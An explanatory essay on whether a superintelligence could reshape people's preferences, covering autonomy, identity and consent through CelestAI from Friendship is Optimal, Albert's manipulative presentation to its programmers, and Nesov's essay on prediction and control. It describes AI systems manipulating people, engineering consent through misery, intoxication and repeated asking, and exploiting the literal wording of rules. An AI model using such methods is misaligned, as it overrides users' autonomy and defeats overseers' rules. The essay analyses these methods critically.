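# Whether a superintelligence could reshape a person's preferences, and what that means for identity and consent

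## What preferences, autonomy, identity and consent mean here

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some writers argue that such a mind, if it knew a person fully, could lead that person to want almost anything. The weak form of this claim is that a superintelligence could change some of a person's preferences. Few people would dispute that, since parents, friends and advertisers already do it. The strong form is that a superintelligence could install any preference it chose, by means the person would accept. For example, it could lead a vegetarian of thirty years to prefer steak, or a devoted father to prefer never seeing his children, without either of them objecting at any point.

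Four questions bear on how much of the strong form is true: whether the change is possible, how well anyone can know a person from their writing, whether the changed person is still the same person, and whether consent to the change can be valid. The answers depend on words that philosophers, economists and psychologists use differently.

### Preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. This means that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing above another, whereas "good" or "desired" can describe a single thing. Nobody has a preference between every pair of outcomes. A person may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, and in some such cases further thought could lead her to any of several rankings. Giving a person a ranking where she had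 none is easier than reversing one she already held.

Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from a person's choices. On the simplest rule, if someone picks X from a set that also contains Y, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. This rule can fail because of manners, as when a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Researchers in machine learning usually allow for some error in choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). Here E[U(c)] is the option's expected value to the person, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. At β = 1, if two options differ by one unit of value, she picks the better one about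 73% of the time.

The formula also shows a limit on what we can infer from choices. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so the same record of choices fits both a woman who tends to pursue what she likes and a woman who tends to pursue what she dislikes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a general proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation cannot establish both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality without some normative assumption.

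Stated preferences come from asking. People may answer dishonestly, and the wording of a question can shift the answer.

Extrapolated preferences are what a person would want if she knew more and had reflected longer. Richard Arneson's version, a standard one, has her deliberate thoroughly and calmly, with all the pertinent facts and no errors of reasoning. Working out what she would then want is not easy. Franklin and colleagues add that calm reflection is a contestable standard, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, which suggests that reflection may have no finished ranking to uncover. Reflection could then lead the same person to different preferences, and whoever guided it would have some influence over which ones she reached.

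A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including which changes to them are acceptable. A smoker who would prefer not to want cigarettes has one. So does someone who is happy to acquire new tastes by learning but not by subliminal advertising. Franklin and colleagues use a separate term, "preference-change preferences", for preferences about the method of change. They think a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

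### Changing a belief, a plan or a preference

Reshaping means deliberately changing what a person prefers, rather than only what she believes or does. Suppose a shopper buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it protects her teeth, though she slightly dislikes the taste. If the shop runs out and she decides to buy it elsewhere tomorrow, only her plan has changed. If a friend convinces her that fluoride does nothing and she switches to a mint paste she finds more pleasant, she has changed a belief about how to keep her teeth healthy, but she still wants healthy teeth as much as before. If she switches to mint because she no longer cares much about her teeth, her preferences have changed.

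Suppose, using invented numbers, that healthy teeth are worth 10 to her, the nicer taste of mint is worth 1, and she thinks fluoride raises her chance of healthy teeth from 60 to 80 percent. Fluoride scores 8 (80 percent of 10) and mint scores 7 (60 percent of 10, plus 1), so she buys fluoride. If she stops believing that fluoride helps, the scores become 6 and 7. If she keeps that belief but healthy teeth are worth only 4 to her, the scores are 3.2 and 3.4. She buys mint after either change, so an observer who sees only the purchase cannot tell whether anyone has reshaped her preferences.

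Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of preference change makes the same distinction in general terms. In the model, the value of an option is the average value of all the possible worlds in which it comes about, weighted by their probability. New information changes the weights but not the value of each complete world, while reshaping changes those values.

Economists have disputed how often that happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued, also in 1977, that stable preferences plus changes in prices, income and information could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences questions whether such models can cover every case, and gives evidence that preferences themselves change: appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, and adults lose interest in what delighted them as children. Learning something new about toy trains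 does not explain why a man loses interest in them as he grows up.

### Three routes of change

Someone who wants to change another person's preferences can give reasons, arrange circumstances or rewrite the mind directly. Suppose a woman prefers driving to work over cycling. Her doctor gives reasons when he explains what daily exercise would do for her heart and reminds her how much she wants to see her grandchildren grow up. Her employer arranges circumstances by moving the car park half a mile away and putting showers beside the bicycle racks. She starts cycling because it is now easier, and after some months she comes to like it. A surgeon would rewrite her mind directly if he implanted a device that made cycling feel good to her, regardless of what she thought about exercise or how convenient cycling was.

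The employer's method works because preference and behaviour influence each other. In Franklin and colleagues' proposed framework, a person's surroundings and skills shape both, and behaviour often comes before preference. Their leading example is the recommender system, software that selects what a user sees. It steers what people click on, learns from the clicks, and can change what they like over time.

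Philosophers have long disagreed about how far reasons can change preferences. Followers of David Hume hold that a preference is open to rational criticism only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences. An intrinsic preference, one that depends on no other, is beyond such criticism. An argument might still change it, as a piece of music might, but not by supplying a reason. On this view, a superintelligence that used only honest argument could change many preferences and still fall short of the strong form. Hume's opponents answer that some preferences are a kind of belief, or that arguments can appeal to a person's meta-preferences.

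Elijah Millgram raised a different doubt, about preferences that people produce on purpose. He imagined a car salesman who, to do his job better, makes himself prefer the useless extras that his brand sells. The firm lays him off and then offers him a car with all of them. He remembers how he came to want them and decides not to act on the desire. Millgram concluded that the desire had never been genuine, and that such a desire can take hold only if the person forgets where it came from or also acquires the commitments that normally accompany it. The same doubt applies to any installed preference whose origin the person knows, even if someone else installed it.

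Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, though accounts differ on what exactly makes influence manipulative. It does not correspond to any single method of influence. For example, a doctor who tells a patient only the frightening statistics is giving reasons, but may still be manipulating the patient.

### Autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's life by preferences that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which is whatever makes a desire the person's own. The two main kinds of theory differ over authenticity.

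On structural accounts, a desire is mine if I endorse it. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, defined a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Merely wanting to feel a desire is not a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts may want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt compared two addicts. One hates his craving and fights it but always loses, so he takes the drug against his will even though he is satisfying a desire of his own. The other, a "wanton", does not care which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt was writing about free will, and later philosophers applied the idea to autonomy. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, argued that a person is autonomous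 only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him, and that this identification must itself meet certain procedural constraints. Critics object that whatever corrupts a desire can also corrupt the endorsement, and that using a third-order desire to justify the second-order one starts an infinite regress. Frankfurt replied to the regress objection that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask, but this does not by itself answer the worry about corruption.

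On historical accounts, whether a desire is autonomous depends on how the person acquired it. John Christman proposed three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended; her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection; and her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. For the cyclist with the implant, the test is whether she would have resisted had she watched her liking for the bicycle develop and understood its cause. Two people with identical minds today can therefore differ in autonomy if one grew into a desire and a surgeon gave it to the other. On a purely structural account, they must be equally autonomous. Mele pointed out that Christman's rationality condition covered only reflection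 on the desire's past, and Christman agreed in correspondence that he wanted it to cover the present too. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the model from desires to values and character traits. Philosophers draw the line between historical and structural accounts in different places. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008), for example, groups Dworkin with Christman and Mele, apart from Frankfurt.

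### Identity

Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, not just similar. Two similar coins from the same mint are still two coins. A man of sixty is the same person as the boy he was at six, though they have little in common. People who call a religious convert "a different person" usually mean only that she is unlike her old self. The question here is whether reshaping someone's preferences could make the phrase literally true.

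On psychological views, whether someone remains the same person depends on links such as memories, intentions and values. Psychological connectedness is the number of direct links between a person at two times. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being twenty, but she remembers being fifty, and at fifty she remembered being twenty. She is therefore continuous with herself at twenty, even though few direct links remain. A superintelligence that altered her values slightly each year could preserve the chain, but altering all of them overnight would cut many links at once. Derek Parfit argued that connectedness and continuity matter more than identity.

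On the biological view, a person is a living human organism, so she continues to exist as long as the organism lives, however much her preferences change. On narrative views, a change becomes part of someone's life by fitting into a story she can tell about herself, and a slow loss of faith may fit such a story better than an overnight one.

The choice between these views already matters in cases of severe dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and conceded that if he was wrong he would have to abandon many of his conclusions about patients' rights. The choice matters similarly for someone who consents to having her preferences reshaped, because if she does not survive the change, she has consented to being replaced by someone else.

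### Consent

Medical ethics usually sets three conditions for valid consent. The patient must be competent, meaning able to understand the proposal, weigh it and decide. She must have the relevant information, including the risks and the alternatives. And she must decide voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. If she signs a consent form while delirious, misinformed or under threat, her consent is not valid.

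The requirement that consent be informed is especially hard to meet when the proposal is to change someone's preferences. L. A. Paul has studied decisions about what she calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, in which people cannot fully know beforehand what it will be like to live as the person they will become. Endorsement, a person's approval of a preference or of a change, can come before the change, from the person with the old preferences, or after it, from the person the change produced. A superintelligence able to install a preference might also be able to install approval of it.

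The strong form of the claim refers to means the person "would accept", which leaves two questions open. The first is whether hypothetical acceptance is enough. It can satisfy Christman's test of autonomy, but a surgeon ordinarily needs actual consent. The second is whether the person would accept each step or the whole course. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000, each only negligibly more painful than the last. Every week he can stay at his current setting or receive $10,000 to advance by one, and he can never go back. Each advance looks worth taking, yet he may end in such pain that he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0. He agreed to every step but would have refused the outcome at the start, and a gradual reshaping of preferences could follow the same pattern.

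### Which cases bear on which questions

Experiments in which AI systems try to persuade people, mainly by giving reasons, bear on whether a superintelligence could reshape a person's preferences. A puzzle about a machine that can prove what someone will do raises the question of how well anyone can know a person. So do digital twins, which are models meant to answer as a particular person would. Proposals to use inferred preferences on behalf of writers and patients raise both this question and the question of consent. An inferred preference is one that others attribute to a person from evidence such as her writing, without her having stated it for the purpose.

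Patients whose preferences changed under brain stimulation are the only real cases of direct rewriting among the nine cases. They bear on whether preferences can be reshaped, and on identity and consent. Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young man who foresees that his values will change, bears on identity and on whose consent counts. The God Machine, an imaginary device that alters people's intentions to prevent grave wrongs, bears on consent and how it relates to autonomy. CelestAI, a fictional AI that needs people's consent before it changes them, and a formal model of an assistant that can change what its user wants both bear on whether preferences can be reshaped and on consent.

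## CelestAI, a fictional AI that needs consent to change people

*Friendship is Optimal*, a science fiction story published online in 2012 under the pseudonym Iceman, imagines an AI that must get people's consent before it changes them, and that gets it from almost everyone. The setting comes from the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*.

In the story, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game from a studio called Hofvarpnir. Hanna, the studio's head and a leading expert on AI, builds CelestAI to run the game and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI becomes far more capable than any human. It learns to upload people, which destroys their human bodies and moves their minds into the game, where they live on as ponies. Over the following decades, nearly everyone on Earth agrees to be uploaded. The last man alive never agrees, and after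 his death CelestAI turns the planet into computer hardware. The essayist Gwern reports in *MLP* that readers split about evenly over whether the story described a utopia or a horrifying dystopia.

According to TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of fiction, CelestAI may not upload people without their consent or directly coerce them into agreeing. It may alter a mind only if the person wants the change at a fundamental level and agrees to it in speech or writing. But CelestAI has to follow only the exact wording of these restrictions. Consent to uploading counts even if the person is drunk or has little idea what she is agreeing to. The program's definition of coercion does not include arranging someone's circumstances so that he chooses to upload. CelestAI can tell Hofvarpnir's employees only what it believes to be true, but it decides which truths to tell and how to phrase them.

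These rules still let CelestAI steer people towards consent, as it does with Lars, who works at the studio. He thinks ponies are girly and goes along with the uploading business for the money. As more people upload, he has less to spend the money on. At an upload centre, a single virtual beer makes him drunk, apparently because CelestAI has put alcohol into his blood, and this makes it easier to get him to agree. He hates his first month as a pony. Then he learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain so that he enjoyed it, but that he would have refused the alteration at the start. He asks why CelestAI did not arrange things so that he would want to be altered, and realises as he asks that it has. He agrees to the alteration and then enjoys being a pony.

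CelestAI uses all three routes of change on Lars. It talks to him, arranges his circumstances, and finally rewrites his mind. The first two serve to get him to say yes, and only the rewriting makes him like being a pony.

Uploading itself also changes some preferences. People find ponies physically attractive afterwards because CelestAI adjusts their minds to suit the new world. Someone who agrees to be uploaded has therefore agreed to some reshaping, whether or not she knew about it.

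TV Tropes cites Lars as evidence that CelestAI could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. That is a fair reading of the story, but Lars agrees because Iceman wrote him that way, and we would need an argument or an experiment to show whether real people would give in as he does. Iceman later wrote in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that no existing AI resembled CelestAI, since none was an agent maximising a formal goal. AI agents have become much more common since then.

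### The argument about Lars

After his alteration, Lars spends most of his time drinking and having sex. Readers of the story have debated online whether CelestAI could, and should, lead him to want a fuller life. One argued that a powerful and dedicated enough agent could change anybody's preferences, one preference at a time.

1. No human being has fully consistent preferences.
2. Every inconsistency is a lever. An agent who finds one can use it to get the person to accept a small change in what she prefers.
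3. The person who results is still inconsistent, so she will accept another small change.
4. A long enough chain of such changes leads from any set of preferences to any other.
5. A capable enough agent could therefore lead Lars to any preferences at all, and he would accept each step.

This is the lever argument. Another reader defended Lars against it.

1. A legitimate attempt to change someone's preferences works by telling her facts she did not know, pointing out conflicts among her preferences, or offering new moral arguments.
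2. A fact can move her only if she already has a preference that the fact bears on.
3. Someone could have coherent preferences that include a preference for keeping them as they are. Lars could be such a person.
4. No true fact would then lead Lars to a new preference.
5. Anything that did change him would have to exploit a side effect of how his brain works, and the resulting person would be discontinuous with Lars.
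6. Nobody could therefore change such a Lars legitimately.

The two readers disagreed less than they first thought. Lars's defender accepted that some method could turn a person into a murderer, but denied that every such method was permissible. They still disagreed about whether a coherent Lars could exist. The supporter of the lever argument thought that a mind could be recognisably human or fully consistent, but not both. The defender found a consistent Lars easier to imagine after uploading, when Lars's mind would run on tidied-up code. With a human brain, Lars might forget what he had wanted ten seconds earlier.

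*A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI*, another piece of fiction about a powerful AI, came with a comment that nobody has complete and consistent preferences except the Stoic sages, who are rarer than the phoenix. It adds that a superintelligence could do much worse to us than a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

Some inconsistencies in a person's preferences may not offer a way to reshape them. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a dollar each time to swap his drink for one he prefers. He starts with tea and swaps it for cocoa, then the cocoa for coffee, and then the coffee for tea. He now has the drink he started with and is three dollars poorer. Someone has exploited his inconsistency without changing his preferences.

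The readers also used the word "preference" differently. The supporter of the lever argument counted food, sex, power, sleep and stimulation as values, and a liking for a particular way of satisfying them, such as hot chocolate before bed, as a preference. If Lars wants beer only for the stimulation and switches to poetry because he learns it would stimulate him more, only his beliefs and plans have changed. A superintelligence could plausibly bring about many such changes, but the strong form of the claim also covers what Lars wants for its own sake.

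The same reader suggested that people already have, at some level, most of the preferences anyone has ever had, and that the right conditions bring them out. The defender replied that this would make the word "preference" useless. Gandhi's brain contained the wiring needed for murderous rage, and perhaps a pill could have set it off without giving him any new fact or argument, but he still preferred not to murder.

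### How far small steps can lead

The supporter of the lever argument compared the process to a word ladder, a puzzle in which a player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time. For example, COLD becomes WARM by way of CORD, CARD and WARD. But the comparison also shows how the argument could fail. No everyday English word differs from OCEAN by one letter, so a player can't get from OCEAN to any other word, or from any other word to OCEAN.

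We can test the argument in the same way by drawing each set of preferences a person could have as a point, with an arrow from one point to another if she would accept that change. The table lists five possible states for a vegetarian who avoids meat because animals suffer, along with invented arrows leading out of each.

| State | What she prefers | Steps she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | No meat or fish, but eggs and cheese | To vegan; to oysters |
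| Vegan | No animal products of any kind | None |
| Oysters | Like the vegetarian, but also eats oysters because they have no brain | To lab-grown meat |
| Lab-grown meat | Also eats meat that nobody had to kill an animal for | To oysters |
| Steak | Ordinary steak, with no concern for cattle | To lab-grown meat |

As a vegetarian she is inconsistent, because egg and dairy farming also make animals suffer. A persuader can use this by showing her a film about battery hens, after which she gives up eggs and cheese and becomes a vegan. But the inconsistency doesn't move her towards steak, and nobody can get her to steak from any other state in the table, since no arrow leads there.

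Once she is a vegan, she accepts no further steps. She is then like the Lars the defender had in mind, and the persuader brought this about himself by resolving her inconsistency. If he goes by way of oysters instead, he can always find another step, but he only moves her back and forth between oysters and lab-grown meat.

So even if every inconsistency is a lever, it follows only that an inconsistent person can be moved from her present state to at least one other. The lever argument requires a path from every state to every other. Adding more steps does not help if they only lead her back through the same states.

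A defender of the argument could fairly reply that five states are too few. A real person has an enormous number of possible states, and a superintelligence would find arrows that nobody else had noticed. Suppose each state has *k* outgoing arrows that land at random among a very large number of states. About *e*<sup>−*k*</sup> of the states will then have no incoming arrows, so no chain can end at them. That is 37% of states if *k* is 1, 5% if *k* is 3, and less than 0.005% if *k* is 10. If people accepted many different steps in random directions, the lever argument would be very nearly right.

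But which steps people accept depends on what they care about now. A woman who hates animal suffering will accept steps that seem to her to reduce it, or at least not add to it, and will refuse the rest. If she would accept no step that takes her from caring about cattle to not caring about them, she will never come to eat steak, however many other steps she accepts. A more intelligent persuader is better at finding steps she would accept, but whether any exist depends on her.

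Whether the strong form is true also depends on what counts as accepting a step. If not objecting at the time is enough, then alcohol and misleading omissions create arrows that would not exist if she were sober and well informed. Lars reached his upload by an arrow like that. A lower standard of acceptance makes the strong form more likely to be true, but it also makes her acceptance less reassuring.

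A person could also protect herself by judging the whole course of changes, not just the next step. Lars's defender said he would avoid any activity he expected to dramatically reverse his preferences. Quinn's self-torturer could have used such a rule. The supporter of the lever argument thought it was a good way to avoid derangement, but that it would also rule out improvements. A man brought up in 1820 to approve of slavery could have used it to protect himself from abolitionists. The rule also works only if the person can see where the steps are leading, and a superintelligence would see further ahead than she could.

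### Persuasion and exploited side effects

Lars's defender illustrated the methods he objected to by imagining someone humming a tune that happened to overwrite one of Lars's preferences. He compared this to a buffer overflow, a software fault in which data spills into memory reserved for something else. Humming the tune treats Lars as a faulty machine, whereas arguing with him treats him as a person with beliefs and desires.

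The defender said that the tune would produce a person discontinuous with Lars. He seems to have meant that the new preference would not follow from anything Lars had cared about before. A tune that altered one preference would preserve psychological continuity in the usual sense, because it would leave nearly all of Lars's memories and intentions in place. The defender described the line between the two methods as a moral one, and admitted that only his own preference about how people may change him cleanly separates them.

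Many ways of influencing people fall somewhere between an argument and the tune. *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* describes an AI called Albert that has prepared two presentations to persuade its programmers of something. One is transparent. The other echoes horror films that Albert knows the programmers have seen, and exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth. Albert predicts from its model of the programmers that this second version will work. It consists of words and slides, as an honest argument would, but part of its effect depends on a mistake and would disappear if someone corrected the programmers' mathematics. A sound argument about exponential growth would still be convincing after the correction, and might even become more so.

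The supporter of the lever argument doubted that any such distinction could protect Lars from a superintelligence. To forbid the AI from hacking him, Lars would have to define hacking more precisely than he knows how to, and perhaps more precisely than anyone could. With a looser definition, the AI would either get stuck or find a permitted method that led to the same result. The supporter also asked why Lars should care about the method if the result is the same.

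People often care how something comes about. A chess player who wants to win does not want her brother to bribe her opponent, even though the score would be the same. Similarly, Lars can want his preferences to change only for reasons he can understand.

The difficulty of definition is more serious, as CelestAI's rule against lying shows. If CelestAI knows twenty true facts that bear on whether an employee should upload, it can choose which of them to mention in more than a million ways, and it can put all twenty in more than two quintillion orders. The rule allows it to use whichever selection and order is most likely to persuade the employee.

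One answer is to count a method as hacking if Lars, as he is now, would refuse it once he understood how it worked and where it was meant to lead. This definition needs no list of forbidden tricks, so it would cover tricks that nobody had thought of yet. It resembles Christman's condition that a person would not have resisted a desire's development had she attended to it. The month of misery in the story counts as hacking on this definition, because Lars would have refused the alteration at the outset. Specifying Lars "as he is now" also prevents the AI from first removing his objection to being hacked, which the defender had insisted on.

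But someone has to work out what Lars would say if he understood the plan. The AI may be the only party able to do so, and it has an interest in the answer, so the definition would need an independent judge who could follow what the AI was doing. Explaining the plan to Lars might not solve the problem, because a superintelligence could make the explanation itself persuasive.

Another answer is to remove the AI's reason for looking for loopholes, which is that it still aims for the result the rule was supposed to prevent. If an AI had no stake in what Lars ended up preferring, a rough definition of hacking might be good enough, because the AI would not be looking for methods the definition missed. CelestAI has a large stake in what he prefers, because its goal is to satisfy values and some values are easier to satisfy than others. A full answer to the objection would probably need both an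 AI without that motive and someone able to check that the motive was absent.

### Parents and a five-year-old

Some people who expect that advanced AI will easily change human preferences compare it to the parents of a five-year-old. The child has preferences, but her parents are so much more capable than she is that they can usually change them. The gap between a superintelligence and us might be similar.

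Critics of the comparison reply that parents are not very good at shaping their children's preferences. Advertisers target children because children have strong preferences of their own and get their parents to spend money on them. One critic says that people aged 35 to 44 follow the same pattern of cinema-going as children, which suggests that the children choose the films. Children also take many of their tastes from other children. Another critic points out that many traits are partly inherited, which limits what parents can do. The same critic argues that the reason for banning conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation, is that it harms children, not that it might succeed.

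Conversion therapy is the strongest of these examples. Parents who try it control where the child lives, what she reads and who she meets, and they may keep trying for years. If that much power over a less capable person cannot change who she is attracted to, a large gap in ability does not by itself make every preference easy to change.

However, parents succeed with other things. Most children grow up speaking their parents' language and liking much of the food they ate at home. Parents can also only give reasons and arrange circumstances, whereas a superintelligence might be able to learn how a preference is stored in a person's brain and alter it there. The critic who mentioned conversion therapy accepted that sufficiently advanced technology could eventually persuade people into anything. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to direct rewriting, but it suggests that talk and circumstances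 change some preferences much more easily than others, even when one side has nearly all the power.

### Consent that the asker can engineer

By the usual standards of medical ethics, Lars's consent to uploading was invalid, because he was too drunk to be competent and lacked the information he needed. His consent to the alteration is harder to dismiss, because he knew what it would do and had come to want it himself. But he wanted it because he was miserable, and CelestAI had left him miserable so that he would want it. If a landlord cut off a tenant's heating in January and then offered her money to leave, she might understand the offer and be glad to accept it. Most of us would still say that the landlord had wronged her and that her signature should not count as a defence.

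One reason to ask for consent is that people tend to know what suits them, so their answers help identify suitable proposals. Suppose half of all proposals suit the people who receive them, and people accept 90% of the proposals that suit them and 20% of those that don't. About 82% of accepted proposals will then be suitable. Now suppose the asker is so skilled at getting consent that people accept 99% of proposals, whether or not they suit them. Only 50% of accepted proposals will then be suitable, the same as if nobody had asked. The other reason to ask is that a person has a right to decide what happens to her, even if she decides badly. Engineered consent doesn't respect that right, because the asker has in effect made the decision for her.

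CelestAI does not need great skill to get consent if it can keep asking. According to TV Tropes, it asks again however often someone refuses, and a single yes counts even if she says it in anger or frustration. Suppose it asks a woman every day to agree to be uploaded, and each day there is a one in a thousand chance that she gives in. After ten years, there is a 97% chance that she has said yes at least once. The upload is permanent, even though she may have meant no on more than 3,600 days. If the rules let CelestAI ask her only ten times in her life, the chance would be about 1%.

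An AI that can create minds has another way to meet a consent rule. *The Elysium Proposal* considers an AI that wants to hurt a man called Steve. It may create new minds only if they enthusiastically consent to being created, and it may not torture them. The AI can then try to design a mind that satisfies both rules and still serves its purpose of hurting Steve. The consent rule does not protect people in Steve's position, because the AI chooses whom to ask. In a gentler version from Iceman's story, CelestAI fills the game with ponies designed to suit particular humans, and the ponies happily consent to whatever role it made them for.

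Rewriting an existing person's preferences and then asking whether she approves is much the same trick. Lars is content after his alteration, but he would be content after any alteration that included contentment. His later endorsement shows that the procedure worked, but not whether CelestAI was entitled to carry it out.

Consent can be worth having even when the asker knows what the answer will be. A woman may be certain that her oldest friend will agree to look after her children for a weekend, but his agreement is still worth having because he would have refused if she had asked him to rob a bank. CelestAI, by contrast, could have got Lars to agree whether or not uploading was good for him.

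## A machine that can prove what you will do

CelestAI got Lars to agree because it could predict how a month of misery would affect him. In *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, imagines a superintelligence with even greater foresight, which shows you a formal proof of what you are about to do. Nesov thinks that you are still the one deciding, even though the proof may seem to leave you nothing to decide. Several readers of his essay replied that this would be little comfort.

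### Predicting and deciding

You can read the proof and do the opposite. Suppose it concludes that you will leave by the left-hand door, and you are the kind of person who would then leave by the right. A valid proof cannot have a false conclusion, so either this one contains a mistake or you could never have been shown it. Your readiness to defy such proofs therefore limits which ones anybody can show you. Nesov calls this "playing chicken with the universe" and says it is occasionally useful in designing artificial agents. It doesn't work for someone who follows whatever proof she is shown. The proof really is the reason for her action, and Nesov thinks that is a bad way to live.

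Nesov compares a person to a computer program. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine code, which may look nothing like the original. The machine code will still do what the original specified, even if the programmer deletes the original. In the same way, he thinks, a person's proteins and synapses carry out her way of deciding, rather clumsily, and a superintelligence that simulated her might carry it out better. The superintelligence might work out her answer before she did, but the answer would still depend on her. He concludes that a superintelligence can predict your decisions but can't make them for you.

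The obvious objection is that a machine that can prove what you will do could also manipulate you. Nesov replies that a person can decide something only if she exists in surroundings where she can function. If the machine overwrites her, by force or by subtle influence, she is no longer there to decide, so what happens next is not her decision.

One commenter asked what exactly is no longer present, and whether it would come back if the superintelligence vanished. The commenter added that a cult member who repeats everything the leader tells him has still chosen to obey, and could stop. Nesov answered that we need an account of which influences may reach a person without warping her. He calls this boundary a membrane but does not say where it lies.

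Without that account, the claim is true by definition. Anyone could likewise show that no vegetarian ever eats meat by ruling that whoever eats meat has stopped being a vegetarian. The claim also fits badly with psychological views of identity, on which a woman still exists after a machine steers her into a new career, just as Lars would after hearing the tune. Nesov's claim is more plausible as one about autonomy, meaning that she still exists but the decision is not fully her own. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a later essay in the same vein, says that for things to go right, the superintelligence would have to leave people mostly self-determined and let them grow up on their own terms.

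### Predict, invert and select

Another commenter argued that the distinction between predicting and deciding makes no practical difference. If a machine can predict how a person's choice depends on what happens to her, work backwards from a target choice, and bring about the necessary conditions, then it can determine her choice, within the limits of what those conditions can do. The commenter compared this to boiling a kettle, where the person who lights the stove controls whether the water boils without directing the individual exchanges of heat.

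Suppose a machine's goal is to get Ruth to sign up for an evening class in Italian. She will sign up only if she slept well, it is dry when she leaves work, and a colleague mentions the class at lunch. Each of these conditions can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. To predict, the machine needs to know what she would do in each of the eight. To invert, it looks for the combinations that end with her signing up and finds only one. To select, it makes that combination happen.

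The machine may not control every condition. If each condition it does not control is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, her chance of signing up is as follows.

| Conditions the machine controls | Combinations still possible | Chance that Ruth signs up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12.5% |
| One | 4 | 25% |
| Two | 2 | 50% |
| All three | 1 | 100% |

Each extra condition the machine controls doubles its chance of success, so controlling the last one raises the chance from 50% to 100%. If the machine cannot control the weather, its chance on any one day is at most 50%, but if it can try again every day, it has a 99% chance of getting at least one dry day within a week. Trying repeatedly can therefore make up for a lack of control. Control makes up less easily for not knowing how Ruth would respond. A machine that controlled all three conditions but had to pick a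 combination at random would succeed one time in eight.

If Ruth would not sign up under any of the eight combinations, the machine could not get her to sign up by controlling all three conditions. It would have to find a fourth condition that mattered to her. One commenter expected that a superintelligence with enough time and enough kinds of intervention could guarantee the actions of essentially everyone, by means far short of altering their brains. The commenter may be right but offered no evidence, and, as with the vegetarian and the steak, a better search would still fail if no such intervention could change what the person does.

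Such control may not feel like pressure. One commenter imagined a superintelligence trying to help a man find a spouse. It hacks a self-driving taxi to make it bump into his car when he and the taxi's passenger are both looking for someone new. A friend does a simpler version of this by seating two single people together at dinner. The commenter thought the taxi scheme would count as helping if the machine did it well. Another commenter worried about a machine whose arrangements never failed. We would still make our own decisions for our own reasons, but those decisions would reliably serve someone else's goals.

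Nesov asks whose decision it is, while his critics ask who controls the outcome, so both can be right. The strong form of the claim about superintelligence requires only control. If a machine could lead a devoted father to prefer never seeing his children, that would support the strong form even if he had reached the preference by his own reasoning.

Ruth's case is about a choice, though, and she may have wanted to learn Italian all along. To reshape her preferences by the same method, the machine would need to predict what she would come to want under each combination. That is harder to learn, because nobody can observe a preference as directly as a signature on a form.

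### Announced and hidden forecasts

Showing someone a proof of what she will do can change what she does. A commenter expressed this as a function *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*), the action a person takes when *a*, *b* and *c* happen to her, where *a* is her seeing a proof that she will do A. After seeing the proof, she may do A for some values of *b* and *c* but not others. A superintelligence could arrange *b* and *c* so that she does A. It would then look as if the proof alone had compelled her, when *b* and *c* were just as necessary.

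Suppose a forecaster tells a woman at breakfast either "You will have porridge" or "You will have prunes". With everything else fixed, she could respond in four ways. She might have porridge whatever he says, have prunes whatever he says, be compliant and have whichever he names, or be contrarian and have the other. He can announce a true forecast to anyone except the contrarian. If she is compliant, either forecast would come true, so he decides her breakfast by choosing which to announce.

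One commenter replied to Nesov that a superintelligence forced to show you a proof would look for a proof of what you will do after seeing it. Such a proof may well exist for most people and most predictions. If someone proved that you would have lunch today, you would probably still have lunch. No such proof exists for a consistent contrarian, however intelligent the machine. But another commenter warned that people often wrongly believe they can ignore something, so someone who intends to be a contrarian may not manage it.

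The contrarian can't defy a forecast she never sees. If she usually has porridge, the forecaster can write "porridge" on a slip of paper, seal it in an envelope, and be right. He can also steer her with a forecast he knows is false, announcing porridge when he wants her to have prunes. Her rule makes her impossible to forecast openly, but very easy to control for anyone who knows the rule and is willing to lie. She would do better to toss a coin, since no forecast would then affect what she had.

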